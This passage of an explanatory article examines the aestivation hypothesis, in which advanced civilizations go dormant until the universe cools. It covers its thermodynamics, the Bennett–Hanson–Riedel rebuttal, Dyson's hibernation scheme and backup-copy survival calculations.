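| They can hold their territory against others | Keeps the energy safe until they wake | Sleeping means losing everything to a rival |
| At least some mature civilizations aestivate | Supplies the sleepers, whose guards restrain everyone else | Nobody is asleep |
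| Aestivation is nearly invisible | Reconciles the sleepers with an apparently empty sky | Astronomers should have found them already |

Sandberg and colleagues consider the first two assumptions likely. A billion-year lead would be plenty of time to take over the local supercluster, a group of many galaxy clusters. They find coordination and defence harder to judge.

On coordination, they suggest that a civilization must learn to restrain its members to survive its dangerous technologies, so the ones that last will be good at it. A civilization could also build enforcement into the decisions it makes before its colonizing machines leave. But stopping people from destroying the world is easier to justify than stopping them from using a little energy now. A small group that woke early and ran a few simulations would threaten nobody's survival, but the civilization would still have to restrain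 it for hundreds of billions of years.

The fifth assumption is deliberately weak. One aestivating civilization would be enough if we happened to live in its territory, although an explanation that puts us in an unusual place is less convincing. The sixth doesn't require anyone to hide, because a civilization that has postponed nearly all its activity gives off very little heat.

### Where the factor of 10^30 comes from

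Erasing a bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so a store of energy E allows at most E/(kT ln 2) erasures. Sandberg and Ćirković write in a blog post quoted by ScienceAlert that a computer ten times colder is ten times as efficient.

The microwave background cools because expansion stretches its waves. If dark energy stays constant, distances will eventually grow as e^(Ht), where H is the expansion rate, and the temperature of the background will fall as

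T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht),

starting from T₀ = 2.7 kelvin today. At roughly the present rate, 1/H is 14.4 billion years, so the sky becomes ten times colder every 33 billion years.

The cooling has a limit. A universe dominated by dark energy has a horizon from beyond which light can never reach us, and theory predicts that this horizon, like a black hole's, emits faint radiation. The temperature of this radiation, called the de Sitter temperature, is ħH/(2πk), or about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. That is 10^30 times lower than the present temperature of the sky, so the multiplier is 10^30. At that temperature, the mass-energy of the Earth could power about a hundred times as many erasures as the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

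The time needed to cool to the floor, the de Sitter temperature T_dS, is (1/H) ln(T₀/T_dS). Sandberg and colleagues put it at about 1.4 × 10^12 years, but thirty tenfold drops at 33 billion years each come to 1.0 × 10^12. Their printed formula also multiplies by H where it should divide. The difference hardly matters to a civilization prepared to wait that long. The existence of a floor matters more, because without one the civilization might always gain by waiting a little longer and never use its energy.

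Bennett and colleagues reject the argument's premise, because a civilization doesn't have to put its waste entropy into the sky. Even if that premise held, the practical gain would be much smaller than 10^30.

### Patience and risk

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization of minds running as software could pause itself, so even a trillion-year wait, which most people would refuse for any reward, would feel like an instant. They also expect an old civilization to have seen most of what the present universe offers, so it would miss little by sleeping. Impatient civilizations might never complete projects as long as interstellar settlement, which would leave patient ones in control of the largest territories.

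A civilization that sleeps avoids boredom but could still be destroyed while it waits. Suppose it has a constant chance λ per year of losing everything. The value of its energy grows as e^(Ht), while its chance of surviving falls as e^(−λt), so its expected gain grows as e^((H−λ)t). Waiting therefore increases the expected gain only if λ is smaller than H, which is about 7 per cent per billion years. If λ were 1 per cent per billion years, the civilization would have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting 280 billion years. Its expected gain would still be a factor of about 16 million, but a civilization that cared more about surviving than about the average might choose not to wait. The outcome depends heavily on guards and backups that could keep the risk low for that long.

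A civilization could also start computing at once and continue as the universe cooled, since a trillion years would be a tiny part of its total lifespan. But a joule used today supports only a tenth of the computation it could support in 33 billion years. If energy limits the civilization, every early computation uses energy that could have run a larger number of computations later.

### Errors that cold cannot prevent

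For the energy barrier that holds a bit in place, the paper uses a standard estimate of the smallest height that works, which, with a missing square restored, is

E_b ≈ kT ln 2 + ħ²(ln 2)²/(8mr²),

where m is the mass of the part that stores the bit and r is the bit's size. The first term guards against heat and shrinks as the universe cools. The second guards against quantum tunnelling and stays the same at any temperature. Once the second term is the larger one, more cold does little to make the memory more reliable.

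Sandberg and colleagues put the crossover at about 10^-8 kelvin, which the sky will reach in some 270 billion years, and suggest that this might be a sensible time to wake. Each erasure would then need about 3 × 10^8 times less energy than it does now, so the Earth's mass-energy would power as many erasures as the mass-energy of about 800 Suns would today. The headline figure is about 10^22 times larger, and would put the Earth on a par with the whole observable universe. After that date, the energy needed for each erasure would keep falling, but the errors that make erasures necessary would no longer become much rarer.

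The crossover temperature depends on how the bits are built. The paper calculates it by dividing the solid matter of a supercluster into as many bits as possible, which, as the paper notes, would eventually require bits lighter than electrons. By the same formula, a bit stored in the position of one carbon atom would reach its crossover at 10^-8 kelvin if it were 0.6 micrometres wide. At a width of one nanometre, the crossover would come at about 0.0035 kelvin, after less than 100 billion years and with only about an 800-fold gain. Heavier bits could benefit from colder surroundings, but a civilization could make fewer of them from the same material.

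### Waste heat and slow thinking

A civilization that computes also warms itself. If it radiates as a black sphere of radius r and uses power P, its temperature settles at

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4),

where σ is the same radiation constant as before. The paper takes a civilization the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, or about 163 million light-years. Even one watt of power, spread over that whole sphere, would keep it at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, ten billion billion times warmer than the floor. At that temperature, the single watt would pay for 3.8 × 10^33 erasures a second.

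A civilization gets more computation from a fixed store of energy by using it slowly. While the civilization's own heat sets its temperature, T is proportional to P^(1/4), where P is the power it uses. Higher power gives more bit erasures per second, in proportion to P^(3/4), but the energy runs out sooner and each erasure takes more of it. The total number of erasures from a store of energy E is E/(kT ln 2), which is proportional to P^(−1/4). Cutting power ten thousandfold therefore gives ten times as many erasures from the same store.

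Sandberg and colleagues work out three cases. The figures below come from their formulas, assuming an energy store of 1.8 × 10^62 joules, the mass-energy of about 10^15 Suns. The last column compares each case with using all the energy at today's 2.7 kelvin.

| Case | Power | Temperature | Time until the energy runs out | Erasures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2 × 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
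| Run at the error crossover | 1.7 × 10^10 W | 10^-8 K | 3 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Run close to the floor | 10^-75 W | 5 × 10^-30 K | 6 × 10^129 years | 4 × 10^114 | 5 × 10^29 |

For the first case, the paper gives 10^80 erasures, which is 10^10 times too few for the power and temperature it uses. The case assumes that protons, and with them ordinary matter, last about 10^33 years. Nobody has seen a proton decay, but many theories predict it. That deadline limits the civilization's gain to a factor of about 400,000. The sky will be as cold as its computers after only about 180 billion years, so sleeping much longer would gain it almost nothing.

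Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic because of the limit on errors. It takes far longer than the first case's deadline, so it works only if protons last at least 10^44 years.

The third case comes close to the full multiplier, but both its schedule and its physics are doubtful. Each erasure would take more than a quadrillion years. At 5 × 10^-30 kelvin, heat radiation has a typical wavelength nearly 200 times the width of the whole civilization, and an object that much smaller than the wavelength radiates much less than the black-sphere formula predicts. The civilization might therefore have to work even more slowly or run warmer.

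Such slow computers could still think. Under the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit, a computer with energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) per step. The paper calculates a clock period of 3.8 × 10^11 years for an energy of kT at the temperature floor, but the formula gives 1.4 × 10^11 years. Neither figure is a real obstacle, because the hardware's mass contains far more energy than kT. Even the mass-energy of one electron would allow a step every 2 × 10^-21 seconds.

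Communication would be a stricter limit, since a signal takes 326 million years to cross the civilization. In 10^34 years, signals could still make about 3 × 10^25 crossings, one after another. The delay would matter little for a goal that splits into local parts, such as making many separate minds happy, but it would greatly hinder one that required the whole civilization to agree on each step.

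Even the smallest gain from waiting in the table is larger than the gain from settling more distant galaxies and using their energy now. By the paper's figures, colonizers travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 69,000 times the mass within 100 megaparsecs. But the two gains multiply, so a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should expand and then wait.

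### What disappears during the wait

A sleeping civilization would let stars burn, galaxies collide and clusters drift apart unless preventing these losses saved more than it used up. That depends on whether the civilization is short of ordinary matter, which it can build with, or of total mass-energy. By the paper's estimates, dark matter makes up 85 per cent of the mass within reach and thin gas between the galaxies another 14 per cent. Stars account for less than 1 per cent, and planets and other solid bodies for about 0.001 per cent.

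A Sun-like star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its whole life, so a civilization that can turn any mass into energy has little reason to stop the star from shining. A civilization that depended on fusion would lose fuel as stars burned. It would want to put them out or enclose them in collectors, and astronomers could notice either. The claim that aestivation is invisible therefore depends on a technology for converting matter into energy almost completely.

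Black holes are a larger loss. About 2.5 per cent of the mass that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, and although a civilization might recover some of the energy, it could no longer build with the matter. It could prevent this by stopping stars of more than 25 solar masses from forming. Adding dust to gas clouds would make them cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. In a galaxy that makes one solar mass of stars a year, this would take about 10^-5 solar masses of dust a year, or roughly three times the mass of the Earth.

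By these figures, the dust would save 2,500 times its own mass. This seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that a civilization short of building material has little use for large-scale engineering. Astronomers regularly see heavy stars form and explode, so if an aestivator controls our region, it apparently doesn't consider even an intervention that uses so little material worthwhile.

Gas can also escape from a galaxy in winds driven by exploding stars and by the black hole at its centre. Large galaxies probably lose less than 4 per cent this way, because the gravity of their dark matter holds most of the gas back, and fresh gas may more than replace the loss. The paper considers wrapping the Milky Way in a graphene balloon and finds that this would take 1.8 million solar masses of carbon. Getting that carbon would mean mining hundreds of millions of solar masses of stars or gas, so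 the scheme probably isn't worthwhile.

Collisions between galaxies fling gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space. To avoid one, a civilization would have to change a galaxy's speed by about 200 to 300 kilometres a second, which it could do only by expelling mass or light in the opposite direction. The fraction of the galaxy left afterwards would be e^(−Δv/vₑ), where Δv is the change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. If the civilization ejected stars at 1,000 kilometres a second, it would lose about a fifth of the galaxy. For an exhaust of pure light, the paper gives a loss of 3.5 per cent, but the formula gives about 0.1 per cent.

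Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization short of ordinary matter wouldn't prevent collisions, because dragging the dark matter along would consume practically all the ordinary matter. But at the corrected figure of 0.1 per cent of the galaxy's total mass, the fuel would be only about 2 per cent of its ordinary matter, which might be less than the galaxy would lose in a collision. Such a civilization could therefore have a reason to steer galaxies too, if it could build the engine.

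The largest loss comes from cosmic expansion. In about 100 billion years, the Milky Way and its neighbours in the Local Group will have separated completely from the rest of our supercluster, and typical clusters will become isolated at about 120 billion years. Every aestivation schedule in the table lasts longer than that. A civilization could move galaxies toward itself before expansion carried them out of reach, using part of each one as fuel. Allowing for the time needed to reach them, the paper estimates that the civilization could collect about 2,700 times the original mass of its supercluster. If it couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel, the figure would fall by a factor of about 100, and escaping each cluster's gravity would reduce it further.

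### Galaxies in the wrong places

Sandberg and colleagues derive a prediction from these losses. Astronomers should look for regions where something suppresses the processes that throw matter into intergalactic space. Signs of this would include fewer hot blue stars and fewer bursts of star formation. Alternatively, they should look for gravitationally bound clusters more massive than standard cosmology allows.

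A civilization that moved galaxies would be hard to miss. Diverting one galaxy over a billion years with an exhaust of light would take the power of about 15 trillion Suns, several hundred times the output of the Milky Way. (The paper's uncorrected figure is 500 trillion.) Gathering the galaxies around a supercluster would take many such engines, and some of their light would scatter towards us even if none pointed our way.

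Astronomers have found nothing like this, so Sandberg and colleagues infer that no civilization in the part of the universe surveyed so far is collecting as much connected mass-energy as it can. Any nearby aestivators must either have little interest in matter outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely without caring whether their colonies stay in contact. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Sandberg, describes the second possibility as local outposts throughout the universe, which we might not notice until we broke their rules.

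Astronomers can more easily rule out sleeping civilizations that intervene to conserve resources than ones that don't. A civilization that let heavy stars explode and galaxies drift away would be indistinguishable from an empty region. This weakens aestivation as an explanation of the silence, because the version that survives the evidence predicts nothing unusual until somebody provokes a sleeping civilization's guards.

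The paper also uses arguments about how we should reason from our own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, we should think of ourselves as a random choice from all possible observers, which favours universes containing many of them. Aestivation could greatly increase the number of observers, so the assumption favours it. But the assumption favours any theory with enough observers, however weak the other evidence. The rival self-sampling assumption considers only observers who actually exist, and suggests that our species may not last. Both might imply that we are more likely to be part of a historical simulation, run after the sleepers wake, than an early civilization. In that case, the empty sky we see would be weak evidence about the real one.

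*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which Sandberg also co-wrote, reduces the need for any such explanation. It points out that people usually propose mechanisms for silencing civilizations to explain the paradox, not because the mechanisms are plausible in themselves. It then argues that, once we properly account for our scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy or even in the observable universe. Aestivation has a better independent motive than most of its rivals, since the idea came from asking what long-term future would be best for a civilization. A civilization that will never be disturbed by others would have the same thermodynamic reason to sleep, and less reason to fear losing its energy while asleep.

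## Whether waiting really buys more computation

Sandberg and colleagues get their multiplier of 10^30 by assuming that a computer's waste entropy ends up in the sky. Charles Bennett, a pioneer of the physics of computation, and his co-authors, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, accept Landauer's principle and the forecast of a cooling sky. But they argue that a civilization can put the entropy today into any matter it owns that isn't yet in equilibrium.

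Reproducing the aestivation result required a model with a rather odd energy store. In the model, a computer swaps its errors onto a memory tape, and a machine wipes the tape when the tape is full. The store supplies the machine with enormous amounts of work but can't take in any appreciable entropy, so the machine has to release the entropy into the sky. Wiping the tape then takes less work when the sky is colder, so a civilization that waits can do more computation with the same store.

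Something with only a few possible states, very far apart in energy, could behave like this store, but planets and gas clouds don't. They can absorb a great deal of entropy, and not all of their energy can do useful work. In 2017, Sandberg and colleagues noted that a civilization could erase information by using up something other than energy, such as an ordered collection of atomic spins. They supposed that making such a resource would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues answer that the universe is full of natural ones, since any two bodies at different temperatures will do.

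### Two blocks and no sky

The earlier example of two metal blocks works for any heat capacity C. If one block starts at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, an ideal engine between them can power the eraser until both reach the average, 250 kelvin. Their combined entropy has then risen by

C ln(250/400) + C ln(250/100) = C ln(250²/(400 × 100)) ≈ 0.446 C.

Dividing by k ln 2 gives 0.64 C/k erasures, whatever the temperature of the sky.

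This works in principle, but the capacity is small. Two blocks with the mass of the Earth would each have a heat capacity of about 6 × 10^27 joules per kelvin and could absorb some 3 × 10^50 bits. A shell of computers around the Sun, erasing 10^47 bits a second, would fill them in about three quarters of an hour. A civilization that wanted to store its entropy locally would need much larger or colder reservoirs.

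### One warm block and a cooling sky

Once the blocks have reached the same temperature, they can't power anything on their own. They are still warmer than the sky, though, and here Bennett and colleagues find that patience does help. Suppose a block at temperature T_R cools to the temperature of the sky, T, while driving an ideal engine. At each moment the engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat into work. Adding this up over the whole cooling and dividing by kT ln 2 gives

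N = (C/(k ln 2))(β − 1 − ln β),

where β is the block's starting temperature divided by the sky's. The sky gains entropy C(β − 1), because all the block's lost heat ends up there, and the block loses C ln β. The difference is the room left for erased bits.

For a block at 300 kelvin and today's sky at 2.725 kelvin, the bracketed term is about 104. If the sky is ten times colder, it is about 1,090. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy, which uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits until the sky has finished cooling. The table also includes a civilization that runs the engine once now and once after the cooling ends.

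| Strategy | Bracket at 2.725 K | Added by the time the sky reaches 0.2725 K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 104 | Almost nothing | 104 |
| Once now, once at the end | 104 | 7 | 111 |
| Patient | 0 | 1,093 | 1,093 |

The greedy civilization does badly because it releases 99 per cent of the block's heat while the sky is still fairly warm, when each joule lets it erase only a tenth as many bits as it would later.

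Its later rounds add almost nothing. When the sky cools by a small amount ΔT, the bracket for that round is about ½(ΔT/T)². Halving the steps doubles the number of rounds but quarters the gain from each, so the total halves, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. With steps of 1 per cent, the 230 or so rounds between 2.725 and 0.2725 kelvin add about 0.01 in total.

### What it costs to start early

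In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, his blog post about the comment, Hanson writes that a civilization can use the negentropy it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal". We can check this with the two formulas. If the civilization leaves the 400 and 100 kelvin blocks alone until the sky reaches 0.2725 kelvin, they will support about 2,625 C/k erasures. If it first uses them to power erasures until both are at 250 kelvin, it gets 0.64 C/k erasures now and exactly 0.64 C/k fewer later, so each early erasure uses up one later erasure. The greedy civilization, by contrast, gained 104 units and gave up 1,093.

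So Hanson is right about the penalty. But by the same calculation, about 99.98 per cent of these blocks' erasures depend on the cold sky. A civilization with only these blocks could be active today without any extra loss, but it would still have good reason to save nearly all of its heat.

Bennett and colleagues reply that the civilization should get more matter. They suggest building a large empty container to trap some of the microwave background at its present temperature. The civilization could then run its engine between the warm block and the trapped radiation, and would still control the entropy afterwards. Once everything inside reached the same temperature, it could build another container.

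They say this needs only a small amount of inert matter, which is optimistic for small objects. A 2.2-kilogram block of iron at 300 kelvin contains about 3 × 10^5 joules of heat. A container would need a radius of about 1,200 kilometres to hold that much energy in background radiation, and adding the block's heat would then warm the radiation only from 2.7 to 3.2 kelvin. Even a wall of graphene one atom thick would weigh some 14,000 tonnes. Larger objects need proportionally less wall, because volume grows faster than area. For an iron ball with the mass of the Earth, the same kind of wall would need under 5 per cent of that mass, but its radius would be more than a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and it would somehow have to keep microwaves in.

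They conclude that a civilization has a thermodynamic reason to wait only after it meets two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, either internally or by leaking heat into the sky. It must also have used that matter until all of it is in equilibrium. Until then, the cooling sky gives it an extra reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter is useful for building containers. The same conclusion applies to any activity that uses negentropy, including what they call "galactic-scale art projects".

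Natural processes continue to produce entropy while a civilization waits. According to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), the largest source of new entropy today, apart from the formation of black holes, is dust that absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. Aestivators might accept this loss because the light is a small part of a star's total mass-energy. But a civilization could capture the light and compute with it without giving anything up, because the dust would otherwise have wasted it.

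This is a problem for aestivation as an answer to the Fermi paradox. A civilization might someday meet both conditions and aestivate, but if civilizations that had already done so controlled our region, the stars around us would no longer be shining.

### Putting the waste into black holes

Black holes are far colder than the sky. A black hole of ten solar masses is at about 6 × 10^-9 kelvin, already below the 10^-8 kelvin that the sky will reach in some 270 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that very large black holes could serve as heat sinks, and calculate that one of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the sky for another 520 billion years. Such a black hole is at roughly 6 × 10^-17 kelvin, and at that temperature a joule could in principle erase 4 × 10^16 times as many bits as it can at the temperature of today's sky. This gain is available now and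 is much larger than what the civilization would get by sleeping for 270 billion years.

Using black holes doesn't avoid the rule that each erased bit needs at least one bit of negentropy. *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics* (2019) treats throwing a bit into a black hole as physically equivalent to erasing it, and estimates that the hole's entropy must rise by at least roughly the one bit Landauer's principle requires, whatever the hole's mass. A hole absorbs little of a signal whose wavelength is much larger than the hole. A larger hole can absorb longer waves, which carry less energy, but it is also colder, so each joule adds more entropy, and the two effects cancel.

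The need for long waves also makes disposal at the lowest energies very slow. A black hole of a billion solar masses could take in only about one bit every few hours, and one of ten solar masses perhaps ten thousand bits a second. A civilization could speed this up with shorter waves. Waves a tenth as long would carry about a thousand times as many bits a second, because more of them fit side by side, but each bit would need ten times the energy. It would also have to shield the path to the hole from the microwave background, which is far hotter than the signals.

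In principle, the civilization could recover the energy later. Once the sky was colder than the hole, it could run an engine on the Hawking radiation, with the sky as the cold side. But a hole of a billion solar masses would take around 10^94 years to evaporate, far longer than any machinery could last under most theories of proton decay. Energy could be recovered sooner from smaller holes, but they are warmer places to put the waste. In practice, a civilization that used large holes would probably lose the energy for good, but the loss per bit would be so small that it might not matter.

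### What the simple models leave out

Sandberg and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. Sandberg confirmed privately that the comment had summarized their argument fairly, and they helped by email with the modelling, but the model isn't theirs. Sandberg and Manheim later wrote in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that nobody who corrects errors can survive forever on a finite amount of "energy or negentropy". This is compatible with the objection, but they don't cite it. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) derives Landauer's limit from the entropy of the memory and its surroundings, as the comment does. The relevant temperature is that of the memory's surroundings, which needn't be the sky.

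The two groups also disagree on a smaller point, refrigeration. Sandberg and colleagues say that cooling a computer below its surroundings necessarily wastes energy, so the best method is to connect it to the coldest natural sink. Bennett and colleagues argue that an ideal refrigerator is a heat engine run backwards, so the civilization can recover the negentropy it used by letting the computer warm up again through an engine. Cold memories make fewer errors, which is therefore a reason to refrigerate the computer but not much of a reason to wait for the universe to cool. Physicists can already cool small clouds of atoms below a billionth of a kelvin.

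Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may fail in the far future. They treat the sky as an infinite sink that changes only in temperature. But a finite volume has access to only a finite number of the background radiation's modes of vibration, and they say this might invalidate both the aestivation argument and their rebuttal. Nobody has shown that photons are exactly massless, either. Experiments rule out only masses above about 10^-18 electronvolts, and the thermal energy at the sky's final temperature is more than 10^15 times smaller than that. A photon with a mass far below the experimental limit could still be too heavy for such a cold computer to emit.

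Radiators also shed heat more slowly as the universe cools. The number of bits a civilization can erase per second without overheating is proportional to T³, so it falls a thousandfold with each tenfold drop in temperature. A radiator the size of the Earth could support about 6 × 10^31 erasures a second at 2.7 kelvin, but only three million at 10^-8 kelvin. Using up the Earth's mass-energy at that rate would take around 6 × 10^58 years. If protons decay, a planet-sized civilization would therefore need a far larger radiator to get the full benefit of waiting before its matter decayed.

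Insulation has limits too. A 2.2-kilogram iron block at room temperature radiates about 12 watts. To stay warm while the sky became ten times colder, it would need insulation that cut this loss by a factor of more than 10^13. A civilization could avoid the problem by storing its energy as fuel, but in the block model, waiting only works if the block retains its heat.

### What remains of aestivation

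A civilization that can no longer expand might still benefit from sleeping. Once cosmic expansion has isolated its cluster of galaxies, "all accessible matter" will mean that cluster instead of a large part of the universe. If the civilization has brought that matter into equilibrium and kept it insulated, it can exploit only the temperature difference between itself and the cooling sky, and waiting is the better strategy. By then, it would have been active for a very long time.

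The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled, waking in between, so that a finite store of energy could support unlimited computation. Sandberg and Manheim explain that this fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the sky then never cools below the de Sitter temperature.

Running a computation faster creates extra entropy, called friction, so a civilization has a reason to compute slowly whatever the temperature of the sky. If friction is the only loss, a single machine with a fixed stock of negentropy can perform a number of steps proportional to the square root of the time it has. Hanson concludes that a civilization should run slowly but start as soon as possible. Sleeping through the first half of the available time would lose it 29 per cent of its steps. But if it has 10^33 years, sleeping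 for 270 billion years would lose only about one step in 10^22, so this is a weak argument against waiting.

A civilization might also go dormant for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics. If it was bored with the present universe, it could pause while automated explorers collected something new for it to think about. It could also wait for better building materials. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that over about 10^12 years, stars will turn ordinary matter into roughly 20 per cent hydrogen, 60 per cent helium and 20 per cent heavier elements, which may be more useful for computers. Or it might wait until cosmic expansion had carried potential rivals out of range, though it would have to survive alongside them until then.

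## Staying safe while dormant, and waking up

A dormant civilization has to keep its minds intact, protect its energy and wake at the right time, with nobody awake to correct a mistake. In the 1970s, Freeman Dyson worked out the first detailed plan of this kind, a scheme of ever longer hibernations. He wanted to know whether life could last forever, and in his scheme life hibernates mainly to get rid of heat rather than to wait for the universe to cool.

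### Dyson's hibernators

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so life could move into whatever body suited a cold universe. He then proposed a scaling rule: a copy of a living creature that runs at half the temperature lives the same life at half the speed, so subjective time passes in proportion to the creature's temperature θ. Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, and the heat needed to carry that entropy away is also proportional to θ, so the creature's power use is proportional to θ². At half the temperature, each thought takes half the energy and twice as long, so the creature uses a quarter of the power.

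This can't go on indefinitely, because the maximum power that a radiator with a given number of electrons can give off is proportional to θ³. As the creature cools, its ability to shed heat falls faster than its heat production. Dyson considered a society as complex as present-day humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere. By his formula, it couldn't run continuously below about 10^-21 kelvin. At that temperature it would still use a tiny, constant amount of power, so any finite store of energy would run out.

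Sleep avoids the limit because the radiator keeps giving off heat while thought has stopped. If the society is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average heat production is proportional to gθ², so it can keep cooling as long as it keeps reducing g. Dyson let both g and θ fall as t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. Total subjective time is then the integral of t^(−2α), which grows without limit if α is no more than 1/2. Total energy is the integral of t^(−3α), which stays finite if α is more than 1/3.

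Dyson chose α = 3/8 as an example. When the universe is 100 million times its present age, the society would be at 0.3 kelvin, awake for a thousandth of the time and thinking a thousand times more slowly than we do. By then it would have had only about 100 times as many moments of experience as would fit into the universe's history up to today, but that number would keep growing without limit. He calculated that the society could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

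### The alarm clock

In 2000, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. The first obstacle is the temperature floor that comes with constant dark energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a 2004 text by Dyson himself to support the point that continued acceleration would defeat the scheme.

The sleepers also need an alarm clock. A clock that obeys Dyson's scaling rule has a minimum operating temperature, so it uses up energy just as the society would have without hibernating. Krauss and Starkman argue that even a clock that needed energy only at the moment of waking would eventually exhaust the energy supply. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will also break one day, and the sleepers will never wake if nobody is awake to repair it.

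In *fate of life*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a clock made of two balls that drift towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. The balls have to move more slowly for a longer sleep. Eventually the uncertainty principle makes the collision unreliable, because no one can fix both the position and the speed of a ball exactly.

These objections are serious for a society that wants to wake infinitely often, but much less so for one that sleeps once. The smallest achievable uncertainty in the position of a free ball of mass m after a time t is about √(ħt/m). For a one-kilogram ball, that is 30 nanometres after 270 billion years and a metre after about 3 × 10^26 years. Energy isn't much of a problem either. A one-watt clock running for 1.4 trillion years would use the mass-energy of about half a tonne of matter, though it could still break in that time.

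Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that a finite system has a gap between its two lowest energy levels, and can no longer process information once its temperature is far below that gap. Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted that this would kill digital life, which stores information in discrete states, but thought analog life could survive. His example was a cloud of charged dust grains, like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. As the cloud's size L grows, its temperature falls as 1/L. The volume each grain can move in grows as L³ and its range of momenta shrinks as L^(−3/2), so the number of states open to it grows as L^(3/2), and there is no fixed gap.

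Dyson's reply doesn't address the alarm-clock problem, and nobody has shown that a dust cloud could think. The two sides never agreed. Krauss recalls in *In Praise of a Great Contrarian* (2020) that he and Dyson spent much of their time together in 2005 debating the question, and he still believes Dyson was wrong.

### Stored minds and spare copies

While dormant, a mind that runs as software is stored data, so a machine can copy it exactly and repair it by comparing copies and keeping the majority version of each bit. Suppose a mind takes up 10^15 bits, each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a century, and the machine compares the copies every century. With three copies, the majority version of a bit is wrong with a probability of 3 × 10^-12, so about 3,000 errors get through each time. With nine copies, the probability is about 1.3 × 10^-28, and there will probably be no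 errors in 1.4 trillion years. Resetting all the flipped bits over that time would take only a few thousandths of a joule at the Landauer minimum, even with the sky at 2.7 kelvin, though the checking machinery would need far more.

The copies also need to be kept somewhere stable. A vault orbiting a Sun-like star would outlive the star, and Dyson estimated that passing stars will pull planets like ours away from their stars within about 10^15 years and seriously disturb their orbits much sooner. Sandberg and colleagues suggest deep space, which is stable apart from occasional micrometeors and cosmic rays.

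Majority votes don't help if something destroys all the vaults. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how many copies a mind needs to have some chance of surviving forever. If each copy has an independent chance μ of being destroyed in each period, and survivors quickly replace lost copies, the chance of losing all N(t) copies in period t is μ^N(t). The chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − μ^N(t) over all future periods, which is zero if the number of copies stays constant.

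But the product is greater than zero if the terms μ^N(t) have a finite sum, which only requires N to grow as log_a(t), with a between 1 and 1/μ. The sum is then finite because μ^(log_a t) equals t^(log_a μ), and log_a μ is less than −1, so the terms shrink faster than 1/t.

For example, suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of destruction per century. If lost copies are replaced, two copies would last about a million years on average. But suppose the civilization keeps two copies for the first nine centuries, three up to the 99th, four up to the 999th, and so on. The risk of losing every copy is about 9 × 10^-4 in the first stretch, 9 × 10^-5 in the second, and a tenth of the previous stretch's risk in each one after that. The total risk over all time is one in a thousand. After 1.4 trillion years, the civilization would have only twelve copies.

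All of this assumes the copies fail independently. Some correlation does little harm. If a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, the civilization needs roughly N/(1 − r) copies instead of N, so the number still grows only logarithmically. But a danger that threatens every copy at once, and never becomes less likely, makes it impossible to survive forever. In the example, adding a one-in-a-billion chance per century of losing all the copies together would reduce the civilization's chance of lasting 1.4 trillion years to less than one in a million.

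Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers shared by many copies to be the main risk in practice. One is a fault in the repair system, which could ruin every copy it looks after. They propose several independent repair systems, with further systems to replace the ones that fail, in a tree that grows very slowly. Placing vaults in separate clusters of galaxies also helps, because the same accident is unlikely to destroy them all. But after about 100 billion years, cosmic expansion will prevent the survivors from reaching another cluster to replace a lost copy.

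### How much risk is acceptable

Let λ again be the yearly risk of losing everything, this time with backups in place. λ must be below ln 2/(1.4 × 10^12), or about 5 × 10^-13, for even odds of surviving the 1.4 × 10^12 years that Sandberg and colleagues give for the full wait. For a 99 per cent chance, it must be below about 7 × 10^-15. The shorter sleep of 270 billion years allows risks about five times higher.

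A civilization could hardly confirm such low risks by experience. If a vault had survived for the universe's whole 13.8-billion-year history, that would show only that its yearly risk was below about 2 × 10^-10, with 95 per cent confidence. To establish a limit of 5 × 10^-13 with the same confidence, the civilization could watch a million vaults for six million years without a loss. It would still learn very little about rare dangers that threaten all the vaults together.

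Yet a civilization that maximizes its expected computation would accept much higher risks. It would keep waiting as long as λ, its yearly risk of destruction, is below the expansion rate H, about 6 to 7 × 10^-11 a year. If λ is 6 × 10^-11 and the full 10^30-fold gain takes a trillion years, the civilization's chance of surviving is e^(−60), or about 10^-26. Its expected computation is still roughly 10,000 times what it could do today, so it would choose to go dormant.

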